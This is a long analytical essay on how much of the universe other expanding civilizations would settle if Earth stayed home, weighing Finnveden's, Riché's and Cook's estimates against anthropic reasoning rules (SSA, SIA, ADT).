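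This removes most of the range in which we are alone. Their rerun of Sandberg's model gives a 26% chance that n is below one, compared with the original 38%, possibly because they entered the spread of 50 in natural logarithms, which would make it only about 22 orders of magnitude. Applying the limit lowers the 26% to 2.4%. For the Milky Way, the chance falls only from 48% to 32%, because a galaxy with few expected civilizations can still belong to a universe with many.

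Cutting off the tail at 5% is crude, but a standard Bayesian update weighting every value of n by 1 − e⁻ⁿ would leave even less, under 1%. The argument depends on whether our existence should count as evidence in this way. Baak and Snoek compare it to a coin landing heads many times in a row, which is evidence that the coin has two heads even if we already know the result. But someone tossing the coin could have seen tails, whereas nobody could have observed a universe without observers. If the universe is large enough, civilizations will arise somewhere in it even if n is 10⁻³⁰, and each will find only one civilization, its own. Whether our existence should still favor large values of n depends on the rule for updating on it, and Baak and Snoek acknowledge that their premise is disputed.

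Accepting the premise would not determine d either. If n is exactly 1, which they take as a baseline, there is a 42% chance that at least one other civilization exists. That civilization would also have to expand and be close enough to reach Earth's share. But most of the range that remains after their cut is far above 1, where there would be many civilizations and d would depend on whether any of them expand.

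### What infrared searches exclude

A civilization that used most of a galaxy's starlight would have to release that energy as heat, so the galaxy would glow unusually brightly in the infrared. Astronomers on the Ĝ survey looked for such galaxies in data from the WISE space telescope. According to Sandberg and colleagues, none of the approximately 100,000 galaxies surveyed contained a civilization using more than 85% of the starlight, and only a small subset could have contained one using more than half.

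This would limit such civilizations to about 3 in 100,000 galaxies at 95% confidence if each galaxy were an independent trial, but they probably aren't. Olson argues that a civilization able to use a whole galaxy has everything it needs to travel to others, and that a mild preference for expansion in any one of its 100 billion solar systems would be enough to start the spread. Heavily used galaxies should therefore come in huge blocks. *The Search for Technosignatures* puts the typical distance to such a block at around a billion light years. A survey of nearby galaxies is then more like a handful of trials than 100,000.

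Sandberg and colleagues use the survey to raise their estimate of the chance that we are alone from 38% to 54%, treating each galaxy as a separate trial. They assume a 50% chance that such civilizations are possible and a 1% chance that any given civilization becomes one. Allowing for blocks of galaxies would make the increase smaller, perhaps much smaller.

The null result shows that we are not deep inside a region that heavy energy users took long ago. But it cannot exclude distant civilizations whose light has yet to reach us, or any that will start later, and these are the ones that would take what Earth leaves. We could never see some of them coming because, according to *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), the expansion of space makes the front of fully used regions advance faster than light if probes are fast enough and settlers take long enough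 to make full use of each region.

### Civilizations that stay home or stay hidden

The universe could also be full of civilizations that never leave their own neighborhood. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that exponential growth may be unsustainable for any intelligent civilization. If so, we can infer little from the silence about how many there are. For the choice facing Earth, a million civilizations that never expand are the same as none, since d is 0 either way. But whatever stops all of them might stop settlers from Earth too.

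This explanation works only if almost every civilization stays home. Sandberg and colleagues point out that if 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% would still leave most of the puzzle unsolved. The same is true if 99% choose to stay home. Hanson and colleagues add that selection makes individual motives mostly irrelevant. Species, cultures and organizations on Earth have tended to spread into empty territory when they could, and those that spread end up holding most of it.

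In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) argues that some expansion becomes hard to refuse once AI systems can build and repair industry in space without supplies from home. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would be enough to visit every star within 100 light years. Accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to 1% of light speed takes about as much energy as a square kilometer of solar collectors near Earth gathers in a few hours. Ivliev argues that placing backups in other star systems is rational whenever pV > c, where p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe at home, V is the value of surviving it and c is the cost of the backups. Since c is tiny, he thinks at least some civilizations would send them. Those civilizations would have reasons to do it quietly, with small probes that are dormant most of the time and give off little heat.

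The proposal is conceptual and includes no new data. Its inequality also explains why a civilization would leave home better than it explains why one would fill galaxies. If each site had an independent 10% chance of being destroyed, five sites would cut the chance of losing them all to one in 100,000, and a million more would add almost no protection. A civilization that wanted only insurance could stop after a few stars and leave d at 0. Ivliev himself concludes that old civilizations with this ability probably never arose close enough to reach us, since even quiet probes should have left something in the Solar System.

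Other quiet civilizations might take galaxies, and then d would be above 0 no matter how little we could see of them. Seeing no other civilizations is therefore weaker evidence that none will take galaxies in the future.

*Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) considers the hypothesis that evolution on a galactic or larger scale has left mostly species that are inconspicuous to observers who could travel between stars. This is compatible with Hanson's selection for expansion, since a civilization could be both large and hard to see. If conspicuous species are rare because of conflict, though, something must be eliminating them. An empty-looking sky would then be a sign of powerful neighbors, who could take the galaxies Earth left alone and might also take them from any settlers Earth sent.

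## The view that others would take most of what we leave

Sandberg's calculation does not use our existence as evidence of how common life is. If our existence does count as evidence, life is probably much more common than his median estimate, and something other than its rarity has to explain why we have detected no other civilizations. One possible explanation is that others have started expanding but have not had time to reach us. In that case, they would later take most of whatever we left unclaimed.

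*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden 2019) introduces the argument with round numbers. If one civilization arises for every 10¹⁰ stars, the observable universe would have produced about a trillion, and at least one would almost certainly have settled the Milky Way by now. If one arises for every 10²⁰ stars, there would be about a hundred, and it wouldn't be very surprising if none had arrived. If one arises for every 10³⁰ stars, there is almost certainly nobody else.

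The lack of visible aliens rules out a trillion civilizations, but it is consistent with a hundred or with only ours. Finnveden decides between these possibilities by counting copies of our civilization. A large enough universe contains many exact copies, and it contains 10¹⁰ times as many if civilizations arise once per 10²⁰ stars as if they arise once per 10³⁰. He therefore gives the more crowded universe 10¹⁰ times the weight, either because it makes our existence more likely or because all those copies make the same choice we do.

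### How common expanding civilizations would be

The full calculation concerns f, the fraction of Earth-like planets that ever produce an expanding civilization. This is the chance that life begins, times the chance that it becomes intelligent, times the chance that an intelligent species expands. For the origin of life, Finnveden uses Sandberg's very wide probability distribution but moves its center from one origin per planet to one per 10¹⁰⁰ planets, to make the starting point as unfavorable as possible to his conclusion.

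He then calculates how many planets formed early enough and close enough for their settlers to have reached us by now. He assumes that probes travel at 80% of light speed and stop every 300 million years to regain speed, and that civilizations take about 4.55 billion years to appear after their planet forms, as ours did, with a standard deviation of a billion years. This gives N = 1.74 × 10¹⁶ planets, and the chance that none of them produced settlers is (1 − f)ᴺ.

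Sandberg's curve is so wide that it is nearly flat over the few powers of ten that matter here. Each power of ten therefore starts with about the same weight, and the weight after both adjustments is roughly proportional to

f × (1 − f)ᴺ.

The factor f comes from counting copies and gives crowded universes more weight. The other factor hardly matters until f approaches 1/N, then falls to almost nothing, because settlers would already have reached us. The weight therefore peaks near 1/N. Finnveden's median for f is 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷, and moving the center of the curve back up to one origin of life per planet raises it only to 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷. Hardly anything we might learn about the chemistry of early life would change the result, as long as it left f a reasonable chance of being near this value.

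At the median, settlers would by now have reached about half of all galaxies. At the peak it would be a little over 60%.

Finnveden assumes that at least one intelligent species in 10,000 expands, which excludes universes where expansion is practically impossible. Counting copies gives a lot of weight to universes full of civilizations that never expand, because our existence is evidence that life and intelligence are common, but not that intelligent species go on to expand. Katja Grace has used this to argue that the self-indication assumption strongly predicts that we will never leave the solar system. Excluding these universes is reasonable when estimating what Earth would lose by staying home, since it would lose no galaxies in them. But Finnveden's results then depend on expansion being possible and don't show that it is.

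### Earth's share and how much of it others would fill

Finnveden estimates how civilizations would divide space by simulating a sphere with a radius of 40 billion light years. It contains roughly 400 billion galaxies, which he represents by about 100,000 random points. The simulation runs from the Big Bang until the universe is about 60 billion years old, when almost no new planets are forming. At each time step, every unclaimed point has a small chance of producing an expanding civilization, which then spreads at 80% of light speed and keeps every point it reaches first. The simulation leaves out any civilization that would have reached Earth before today, since we know none did.

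Finnveden then compares when others would first reach each point with when settlers leaving Earth now would get there. Earth's settlers arrive first at only 5% of the reachable universe, averaged over the possible values of f. If nobody had come from Earth, other civilizations would eventually have taken 64% of that 5%, and the other 36% would have stayed empty. So the displaced fraction, d, is 0.64.

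Earth's share is small partly because we are late. Because space is expanding, a civilization that started 5 billion years ago could reach 2.7 times the volume we can, while one that starts 10 billion years from now could reach only 15% of the volume we can.

By Ord's count, about 10 billion galaxies are within reach at 80% of light speed. The share of Earth's civilization would be about 500 million galaxies. If it did not expand, others would settle about 320 million of those and about 180 million would stay empty.

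Other civilizations therefore reduce the loss from staying home in two ways. First, they would reach 95% of the galaxies in an empty-universe estimate before we could, which reduces the loss by a factor of 20 whatever they do with those galaxies. Second, they would settle most of the remaining 5% if we stayed home, which reduces the loss further only if they make good use of them. If they use galaxies as well as we would, staying home loses slightly under 2% of what it would lose in an empty universe.

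Finnveden considers the factor of 20 mostly negligible, since estimates of how much value the far future could hold already differ by tens of orders of magnitude. A smaller share makes success less valuable, but 500 million galaxies are still vastly more than one solar system, so the factor barely changes how success compares with staying home. The 64% does change that comparison, because it means much of the value could exist even if Earth stayed home.

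### Why the average differs from the typical case

At the median value of f, Earth's settlers get 0.5% of the reachable universe, and other civilizations would eventually have taken nearly all of that space. Settlers from Earth would therefore add almost nothing to the total space ever settled. On average, however, Finnveden estimates that Earth gets a 5% share, and that 36% of that share would otherwise stay empty.

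The averages differ because Earth would get much more space in the few universes where civilizations are sparse. Suppose there is a 95% chance that Earth would get 1% of the reachable universe, all of which others would otherwise take, and a 5% chance that it would get 20%, none of which anyone else would take. Others would then very likely take everything Earth left, but on average they would take just under half of Earth's expected share.

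The average over space is the right one for an expected-value calculation, but it makes 0.64 a poor description of any particular universe. In most of the weighted cases the true figure is close to 1, and the possible loss is concentrated in the few cases where Earth has hardly any competition.

### How sensitive the 64% is

Finnveden reran the simulation with different assumptions, and the part of Earth's share that others would take stayed between roughly 50% and 80%.

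| Assumptions | Part of Earth's share that others would take |
|---|---|
| Main version | 64% |
| Probes start at 80% of light speed and never regain lost speed | 51% |
| Civilizations expand at 50% of light speed and we could see them from afar | 56% |
| Civilizations appear 2 to 4.55 billion years after their planet forms | 60% |
| Civilizations appear 4.55 to 8 billion years after their planet forms | 73% |
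| Planets form earlier and civilizations appear quickly | 49% |
| Planets form 2 billion years later and civilizations appear slowly | 81% |

Some assumptions that look important don't affect d. If probes regain their speed along the way and travel twice as fast, settlers could have reached us from eight times the volume. The empty sky then implies that expanding civilizations are eight times rarer. But each of them can also reach eight times as much space, so d stays the same. The number of habitable planets doesn't affect d either. If there are ten times as many, the empty sky implies that each is a tenth as likely to produce an expanding civilization.

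How much we can infer from seeing no sign of aliens depends on when civilizations tend to start. If most could have started long ago, the silence is strong evidence that they are rare and that few will come later. If most start around now or in the future, it is only weak evidence about how many are on the way.

Counting copies also favors the later dates. Finnveden calculates that the version with late planets and slow civilizations should get about 7.5 times as much weight as the main version, which should get about 6 times as much as the version with early planets and quick civilizations. If all three were equally plausible before this weighting, the weighted average would be about 78%. But astronomers' evidence about when planets formed could easily outweigh the effect of counting copies.

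In a discussion of his results, Finnveden gives a looser range of 30% to 95%. His doubts include whether travel between galaxies is possible and whether conditions for life improved more suddenly than in any version he simulated. For example, gamma-ray bursts might have sterilized most galaxies until recently. Many civilizations would then be starting at about the same time as ours, and the empty sky would not be evidence against them. Finnveden guesses that counting copies would favor such a history by a factor of ten to a hundred. He still considers it unlikely, because different types of galaxies have very different rates of bursts and would not all have become safe at once.

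### A higher estimate

Riché (2025), in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, turns the argument into the general hypothesis that, when making decisions, we should assume other civilizations would eventually claim most of the resources that settlers from Earth would otherwise take. In the posts that follow, Riché estimates that others would recover 84% of those resources, or 64% with a more conservative input.

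The 64% is Finnveden's result, so it is not independent support. Riché derived the 84% from a plot in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, in which Tristan Cook extends Hanson's model. The plot shows how much weight falls on each possible value of the fraction that would stay empty without us. Riché first estimated the average of that fraction by eye at about 0.18, then measured areas on the plot by counting pixels and got 0.16. Subtracting this from 1 gives 84%.

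The two readings differ by two percentage points, which is a fair indication of how precise the 84% is as a reading of the plot. We can be much less certain how well Cook's model describes the universe. Riché did choose the more cautious of two versions of the plot. The version he used takes into account that we see no expanding civilizations anywhere in the observable universe, and it gives a lower recovery than the other, which takes into account only that none has reached Earth.

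The 84% figure comes from weighting each possible universe by its number of copies of us and by how many resources their descendants would get. When Riché weights universes only by the number of copies, he gets about 90%. The figure is higher because this method doesn't give extra weight to sparse universes, where Earth would have a large share and others would recover little of it.

### What happens without counting copies

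Both estimates fail if we consider only what our own civilization causes and don't give extra weight to universes with more copies of us, and Riché finds that the hypothesis is then mostly wrong. Others would recover at most 1% of the resources with Finnveden's input and at most 50% with Cook's. These limits are based on the chance that at least three expanding civilizations would arise in a region the size of the reachable universe. The true figures are probably lower, because Earth gets the most resources in universes where nobody else would come.

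The 1% relies on Finnveden's deliberately pessimistic assumption about the origin of life. That assumption hardly affects his own result, because counting copies overwhelms it, but it matters a great deal when copies don't count. With Sandberg's more generous center of one origin per planet, a rough calculation still gives less than 10%.

The figure stays low because others would take what Earth leaves only if expanding civilizations were neither too common nor too rare. If they were much more common than Finnveden's median, they would already be here, and if they were a hundred or a thousand times rarer, none would come. This range of densities covers only a few powers of ten, while Sandberg's curve spreads its probability over more than a hundred powers of ten. Counting copies moves nearly all the probability into that range, but without it, most of the probability remains on universes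 where we are alone. With Cook's input, the figure can reach 50% because much more of the prior probability is on densities within the range.

So the case for a high d depends mainly on whether copies should count, and much less on astronomy or biology. The range of 50% to 80% in Finnveden's reruns doesn't reflect this disagreement, because every rerun counts copies.

### Another intelligent species on Earth

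The settlers who replace us might also come from Earth, which should remain habitable for another one to two billion years. If humans died out, another species might develop technology and expand. The displaced fraction d excludes this possibility because it covers only civilizations from elsewhere.

In a 2023 comment that Riché quotes, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that one could reasonably put a 90% probability on such a species evolving, and also 90% on alien civilizations settling the solar systems that we would have settled. If these chances were independent and the new species always expanded, the probability that someone would replace us would be 99%. Toby Ord replied that he thinks we are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

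A simple calculation makes it look almost certain that another species from Earth would replace us. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 5.5 million years ago. If a species like the chimpanzee had a constant chance per year of producing one like us, with an average wait of 5.5 million years, the chance that it would not do so within a billion years would be about one in 10⁷⁹.

The trouble is that this takes the average wait from the one lineage that succeeded. Chimpanzees have had just as long and have not built a civilization. If human-level intelligence was a hard step, the date when it appeared tells us almost nothing about how long it usually takes. With a constant chance per year and an average wait of τ, the chance that it happens again within the remaining time T is

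1 − exp(−T/τ).

With a billion years left, the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth is 63% if the average wait is a billion years, but only 1% if it is 100 billion. The chance also depends on how we die out. A disease that killed only humans would leave apes and other large-brained animals alive, whereas a large comet might set evolution back much further.

If another species did appear, its late start might not matter much, because the reachable volume shrinks slowly. Even after a billion years, the species could still reach roughly four fifths of what we can reach now. Riché points out that this possibility could matter even in a universe with no aliens, and for someone who doesn't count copies. It would matter less in a crowded universe, because neighbors would eventually take most of the space anyway.

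The possibility that another species on Earth would build a civilization matters much more if humanity goes extinct than if it decides to stay home. A civilization that stays home still occupies Earth, and other species are unlikely to build a rival one while it lasts. They could do so only if humanity died out while Earth was still habitable. They might then develop the same dangerous technology and destroy themselves with it, or also decide to stay home.

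### What decays in the meantime

Others would usually reach Earth's share later than we would have. Riché guesses from Cook's results that the delay could be anywhere from nothing to 40 billion years or more, depending on the galaxy. Stars would burn fuel throughout that time, leaving less for whoever arrived. A star like the Sun lasts about 10 billion years, while brighter stars last about 3 billion and the smallest can last trillions.

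Riché presents his estimate of the loss as speculative. He gives a 50% chance that the most important resource will be something other than stars, such as dark matter or the thin gas between stars, and that it would decay little. He gives another 20% chance that a new species from Earth fills the gap fairly quickly. In the remaining 30% of cases, stars matter most and the delays are long, and he puts the loss at around 20%. Multiplying 30% by 20% gives an average loss of 6%, which lowers his estimate of what others would recover from 84% to 79%.

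The 20% is lower than the lifetimes of sunlike stars might suggest, because settlers from Earth would take billions of years to reach most galaxies too. Many bright stars would burn out before anyone arrived, whether or not Earth expanded, so the loss includes only the fuel that burns between our arrival and someone else's.

Even a 6% loss from arriving late may be too high an estimate, based on Ord's figures. Settlers who could extract energy from mass through black holes would lose almost nothing. If they could use only starlight, they would lose closer to Riché's 20%, which would lower his 84% to about 67% and Finnveden's 64% to about 51%.

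## Why the same evidence gives opposite answers

People who expect an empty universe and people who expect a crowded one mostly accept the same astronomy. Sandberg and Finnveden use the same curve for the origin of life but center it differently. The two groups disagree about whether our own existence is evidence that civilizations are common. Another dispute is whether people on Earth decide only for Earth.

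### One civilization or a thousand

Suppose a fair coin toss decided how many civilizations exist. Heads meant one, and tails meant a thousand, identical down to what their members see and remember. You live in a civilization and don't know how the coin landed.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) compares you only with observers who actually exist in some reference class. If the class is everyone in a civilization like yours, they all have the same evidence as you, whichever way the coin landed. The evidence therefore can't favor heads or tails, and each keeps a probability of one half.

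Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you count all possible observers. You might be living in any of 1,001 civilizations, and 1,000 of them exist only if the coin landed tails, so the probability of tails is 99.9%.

Anthropic decision theory (ADT) leaves the probabilities at one half and changes how you choose. Under Stuart Armstrong's definition, which Riché quotes in *Decision relevance of worlds and ADT implementations*, you find every decision linked to your own and act as if you controlled them all at once. Identical civilizations with identical evidence will make the same decision, just as identical calculators give the same answer to the same sum. So if you act, the other 999 civilizations will too, provided they exist.

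Now suppose each civilization can carry out a project that does 1 unit of good if the coin landed tails and 100 units of harm if it landed heads. Someone who uses SIA and considers only their own project expects a gain of

(1000/1001) × 1 − (1/1001) × 100 ≈ 0.9.

A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of welfare, uses ADT to add up all the projects that would go ahead and expects a gain of

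½ × 1000 × 1 − ½ × 1 × 100 = 450.

The reasoner using SIA and the one using ADT both go ahead, although the first is nearly certain of tails and the second thinks heads just as likely. The ADT figure is 500.5 times the SIA figure because the two worlds have an average of 500.5 civilizations. That factor is the same for every option, so SIA and ADT always rank the options in the same order. Both methods multiply each world's probability by its number of copies, SIA in setting the probabilities and ADT in adding up the consequences. Someone who did both would count the copies twice and treat tails as a million times as important as heads.

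Someone who uses SSA and considers only their own project expects a loss of 49.5 and refuses. An average utilitarian who uses ADT does the same, because a thousand projects spread over a thousand times as many people raise average welfare only as much as one project does in a single civilization. The choice therefore depends on ethics as well as probability.

Riché treats all these rules as ways of deciding how much a possible world should influence a choice. To calculate that influence, he multiplies the world's probability by how much the choice directly affects there and by how many other decisions are linked to the choice. Someone who cares only about what their own act causes leaves out the last factor, and in that case Riché found that other civilizations would recover little of what Earth left.

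### Cook's comparison of the rules

Tristan Cook's model for the Center on Long-Term Risk applies each rule to the same evidence. Four of its eight parameters describe how hard it is for intelligence to evolve: the number of hard steps, their average length, the time easier steps take, and the chance of passing every obstacle that a planet meets only once. Two describe how long planets can stay habitable and how hostile the early universe was. The last two are the fraction of civilizations that expand and the speed of their expansion.

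Cook's priors are very wide. A hard step can take anything from a billion to 10²⁹ years on average, with equal weight on every power of ten. He assumes that at least 1% of civilizations expand, with a median speed of half the speed of light. His balanced prior makes each additional hard step about a third less likely than the one before. It gives roughly even odds that a region the size of the observable universe produces less than one civilization on average, which is slightly more pessimistic than Sandberg's estimate. A bullish prior favors fewer hard steps, and a bearish one favors more.

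The evidence is that we live 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, on a planet that has been habitable for about 4.5 billion years and will remain so for about another billion. We also see no expanding civilizations. In 26% of the balanced prior, light from such civilizations would already have reached every part of the universe. Nobody could see an empty sky in those cases, so every rule excludes them.

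For SIA and SSA, the table gives the resulting probability that we are alone in the observable universe. ADT leaves probabilities unchanged, so for ADT the table gives the weight a decision-maker should put on the case where we are alone.

| Rule | Bullish prior | Balanced prior | Bearish prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| ADT, total utilitarian | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
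| SSA, among civilizations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, among all observers including settlers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| ADT, average utilitarian | 70% | 89% | 94% |

Changing the rule can move these figures from almost zero to about 90%, while changing the prior moves them by at most 28 percentage points. Cook also considers the possibility that expanding civilizations simulate observers like us, which changes no figure by more than a few points.

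Out of a million universes drawn at random from the prior, the same one makes our observations most likely under both SIA and SSA. It has five hard steps, and about 7,000 expanding civilizations arise in each region the size of the observable universe. The two rules still disagree because they treat nearly lifeless universes differently. SSA weights a universe by how typical we are of the civilizations in it, and a lone civilization can be perfectly typical because there are no others. Universes with almost no life therefore lose little weight under SSA, and the prior contains a great many of them. Under SIA they lose nearly all their weight, because they contain so few civilizations like ours.

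ADT with total utilitarianism also gives more weight to universes where Earth has a lot to gain. In the universe above, settlers from Earth would get about 0.1% of the region that light leaving Earth today could reach. Cook describes another universe that a total utilitarian should weight heavily, where Earth's settlers would get 31% because each region the size of the observable universe has only about 150 expanding civilizations. This weighting makes the 0.2% in the table higher than the SIA figure, even though the two rules lead to the same choices. The 0.2% already includes the size of the stakes, whereas someone using SIA accounts for them later, when comparing options.

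### Cook's disagreement with Hanson

Hanson and colleagues argued that humanity's early appearance in the universe is evidence of expanding civilizations. Cook applies the self-sampling assumption (SSA) to what he takes to be their reference class, civilizations that have not yet expanded, and gets an 85% chance that we are alone.

If intelligent life never evolved around stars that live much longer than the Sun, the date of our arrival would be typical even without expanding civilizations. Cook's prior already favors short habitable lifetimes, and the evidence shifts it further toward them, so expanding civilizations are little needed to explain why we are early.

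Cook also thinks Hanson's argument switches reference classes. Hanson and colleagues infer several hard steps partly from how much longer Earth will be habitable, which Cook reads as a comparison with other planets that are habitable for about 5 billion years. But to conclude that we are early, they compare us with civilizations on all planets, including very long-lived ones. If there were several hard steps and long-lived planets were common, hardly anyone would find themselves on a planet like Earth, so our being on one is evidence against that combination.

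Using the same class of planets throughout removes much of the puzzle. If we count only short-lived planets, several hard steps fit our date well, but we are no longer especially early, because star formation is winding down and all civilizations on such planets arise within about 50 billion years. If we count all planets, our date favors either few hard steps or short habitable lifetimes. Cook's point about consistency seems right. It weakens the inference from earliness but doesn't show that expanding civilizations are absent, and the 85% still depends on his prior about habitability.

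Cook tested that dependence. In one variant, the prior gives only a 0.3% chance that the longest habitable lifetime is under 10 billion years. SSA still gives a 58% chance that we are alone, because the evidence raises that 0.3% to 55%. In another, Cook uses uniform or log-uniform priors for everything and rules out a longest habitable lifetime below 30 billion years. The chance that we are alone is then 59% if we know that no expanding civilization is visible, and 40% if we know only that we are not inside one.

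Cook concludes that anyone who is certain that planets of longer-lived stars can support advanced life should expect expanding civilizations in our future. Only the 40% figure supports this conclusion. Still, learning whether red dwarfs can host intelligent life would be among the most useful discoveries astronomers could make for someone who uses SSA. It would hardly matter to someone who uses SIA, because under SIA the chance of being alone is tiny either way.

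### What SIA implies about our own chances

SIA makes it likely that others exist but less likely that any particular civilization expands. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, calculate the size of this effect. Let γ be the rate at which civilizations at our stage arise in unclaimed space, q the fraction of them that go on to expand, and v their speed. The number of civilizations like ours today is then proportional to

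γ × exp(−K γ q v³),

where K is a constant set by the history of planet formation and cosmic expansion. The first factor counts the civilizations that would arise in empty space, and the exponential is the fraction of space still empty. Olson and Ord give every power of ten of γ the same prior weight. Adding up over all values of γ leaves a total proportional to 1/(q v³), so SIA divides the prior probability of each q by q and that of each v by v³.

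Civilizations like ours can be far more numerous if few of them expand, or if they expand slowly, because more space stays free for others. Suppose you thought it equally likely that either half of all civilizations expand or only one in 200 does. SIA would favor the lower figure by 100 to 1. If you thought top speeds of 10% and 90% of light speed were equally likely, SIA would favor the lower speed by 729 to 1.

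The pessimism about q applies to every obstacle that all civilizations face. If expansion requires surviving new technology and then choosing to expand, q is the product of the two chances. SIA divides the prior for each chance by that chance, so extinction and voluntary renunciation both become more likely. Someone who attributes the low q to a harmless preference for staying home must therefore still raise their estimate of the danger.

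A misaligned AI that spreads between galaxies is an exception. Cook counts such an AI as an expanding civilization even if it destroyed its makers, and it would keep later civilizations from arising just as its makers would have. SIA therefore raises the probability of disasters that leave the galaxies empty, but gives no reason to think that expanding civilizations are more often misaligned.

A search of the sky could undo part of the effect. If a survey able to detect every expanding civilization whose light has reached us found none, the shift toward low speeds would disappear, because we would expect to see many civilizations if expansion were slow. The shift toward a low q would remain. Only a civilization's own successful expansion would reverse that shift, which would be too late to help it decide whether to try.

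Olson and Ord consider the speed estimate a test of SIA. On their default prediction, they say, Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes at 20% of light speed, should run into frustrating difficulties. If much faster travel proved practical, either SIA or their cosmology would be wrong, and the extra pessimism about human survival would lose its support. But the test is weaker if telescopes would already have seen most expanding civilizations, because SIA then no longer predicts such low speeds.

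### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is a story by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, quoted at length in *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* (Turchin 2020). In it, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates they find equally plausible. Both describe a finite universe, one with 10²⁴ observers and the other with 10³⁶. The physicists are preparing an experiment to decide between the theories, but a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely to be true.

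The story is a stronger objection to SIA if the physicists run their experiment and the result favors the smaller universe by a million to one. The philosopher would still favor the larger one by a million to one, and would have to say that an excellent experiment had probably gone wrong. Finnveden's argument has the same structure, so discoveries about the chemistry of early life would hardly change his result.

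Turchin replies that the reasoning is harmless if the sparse and the crowded regions both exist. Suppose two galaxies each began with one living planet, and in one of them rocks carried life to ten billion others. If you wake up on a living planet without knowing which galaxy you are in, the crowded one is the better guess. SSA gives the same answer as SIA here, because all the observers are real. Turchin thinks physics gives good reasons to believe the universe is large and varied enough to contain both kinds of region.

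That reply works only for things that vary from place to place. If the rate at which life begins depends only on chemistry that is the same everywhere, no region has a different rate. We would then be asking, like the philosopher, which of two possible universes is actual, and SSA and SIA would again disagree.

Turchin also criticizes Finnveden for assuming that we should find ourselves where civilizations are densest. Hong Kong is crowded, but most people live elsewhere. If only one universe in a trillion allows life to spread between stars, and each of those has ten billion times as many civilizations as a universe that doesn't, together they still contain only about 1% as many civilizations as all the others. The arithmetic is correct, but Finnveden already multiplies the number of copies by the prior probability of each density. The criticism is therefore fair only if his nearly flat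 prior gives dense universes too much weight.

ADT resolves the problem differently. A philosopher who uses it agrees that the two theories are equally likely and has no objection to the experiment. If he is a total utilitarian, he will still bet on the larger universe whenever his copies face the same bet, because a trillion times as many of them win if the universe is the larger one. This bet, which some people will find just as presumptuous, requires no claim to know physics without experiments and is no odder than insuring against an unlikely event because the damage would be enormous.

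SSA avoids the philosopher's conclusion, but its answers depend on the choice of reference class. Suppose the coin toss also produces civilizations unlike ours, nine after heads and 999,000 after tails. If the reference class includes them, one civilization in ten is like ours after heads and one in a thousand after tails, so SSA now favors heads by 100 to 1, even though nothing about our own civilization has changed. SIA gives the same answer as before because, as Olson and Ord show in general, the total number of observers cancels out, leaving only the number with our evidence.

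In Cook's model this dependence has little effect, since adding every settler to the class raises the chance of being alone only from 85% to 89%. The narrowest class, containing only observers with exactly our evidence, makes a larger difference. SSA then only rules out universes where nobody has that evidence and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Combining this class with a decision theory that counts copies gives ADT's results in the table, including the 0.2% for total utilitarians.

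### If the universe is infinite

Measurements of space are consistent with an infinite universe. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many copies of us whether civilizations were common or rare, so we could not use SIA or ADT to compare the totals.

The usual solution is to count copies per unit of volume. Cook takes a very large finite region and uses averages per volume the size of the observable universe, while Turchin suggests taking the limit as the region grows. Counting by density removes the preference for a universe just because it is bigger, which was the philosopher's reason for preferring one theory. It keeps the preference for universes where civilizations are more common, which is all the argument for a high displaced fraction requires. Treating density as the right measure is an extra assumption that is not part of SIA or ADT.

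Infinity is a bigger problem for total utilitarianism. If the universe already contains infinite good and infinite harm, no finite act changes the total, and every option looks equally good. Cook notes that some proposed solutions give up maximizing a total and may look more like average utilitarianism. On the balanced prior, switching to an average would take someone who uses ADT from 0.2% to 89%, so whether to act as if the galaxies will stay empty could depend on a question in the foundations of ethics. Cook prefers ADT and finds forms of total utilitarianism more appealing in finite worlds.

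### If others stay home when we do

In using the displaced fraction, d, we have so far assumed that other civilizations keep expanding even if Earth doesn't. This is reasonable if we count only what Earth's choice causes, because a decision made here cannot stop a civilization billions of light years away from launching probes. But under ADT, we choose as if we controlled every linked decision. If the civilizations that would have taken Earth's share are linked to us, they don't expand either when we choose not to.

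Exact copies don't raise this problem. Cook cites a conservative estimate by the physicist Max Tegmark that the nearest identical copy of you is about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ meters away. The reachable universe has a radius of less than 2 × 10²⁶ meters, so no exact copy will ever compete with us for a galaxy. If our copies stay home when we do, each leaves its own distant region open to neighbors who are not copies. Counting exact copies multiplies the importance of the choice but doesn't change d.

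Civilizations that merely resemble ours could be much closer. They may face the same technology and similar dangers, and may weigh similar arguments. Suppose that a fraction c of the would-be settlers of Earth's share choose as we do. A rough formula, worked out here and not taken from the literature, is that the displaced fraction falls from d to

(1 − c) × d.

With Finnveden's 0.64 and c = 0.5, others would recover only 32% of what Earth left. At c = 1, they would recover nothing, as in a universe with no other civilizations. The loss would also be far larger than Earth's share, because the whole group would give up its galaxies.

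The formula is exact if the neighbors all make the same choice, with a chance c that they all stay home when we do. If each neighbor decides separately, the formula can exaggerate the effect, because in a crowded region those who still expand can settle galaxies that the others would have reached. Suppose three civilizations on average would eventually reach a given galaxy. The chance that at least one arrives is 95%. If half of all civilizations stay home, the average falls to 1.5 and the chance to 78%, whereas the formula gives 48%.

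Riché separates the space that one civilization adds from the space that a whole correlated group adds. The first is measured by taking the others as given, and the second by removing all the group's members together and estimating what outsiders would fill. Riché recommends the first measure for deciding what humanity should do, and says that the second can guide the group but not humanity directly. The two measures are equal when the group contains only exact copies. With broader correlation, this recommendation is hard to reconcile with ADT, under which a civilization acts as if it were choosing for every member of its group.

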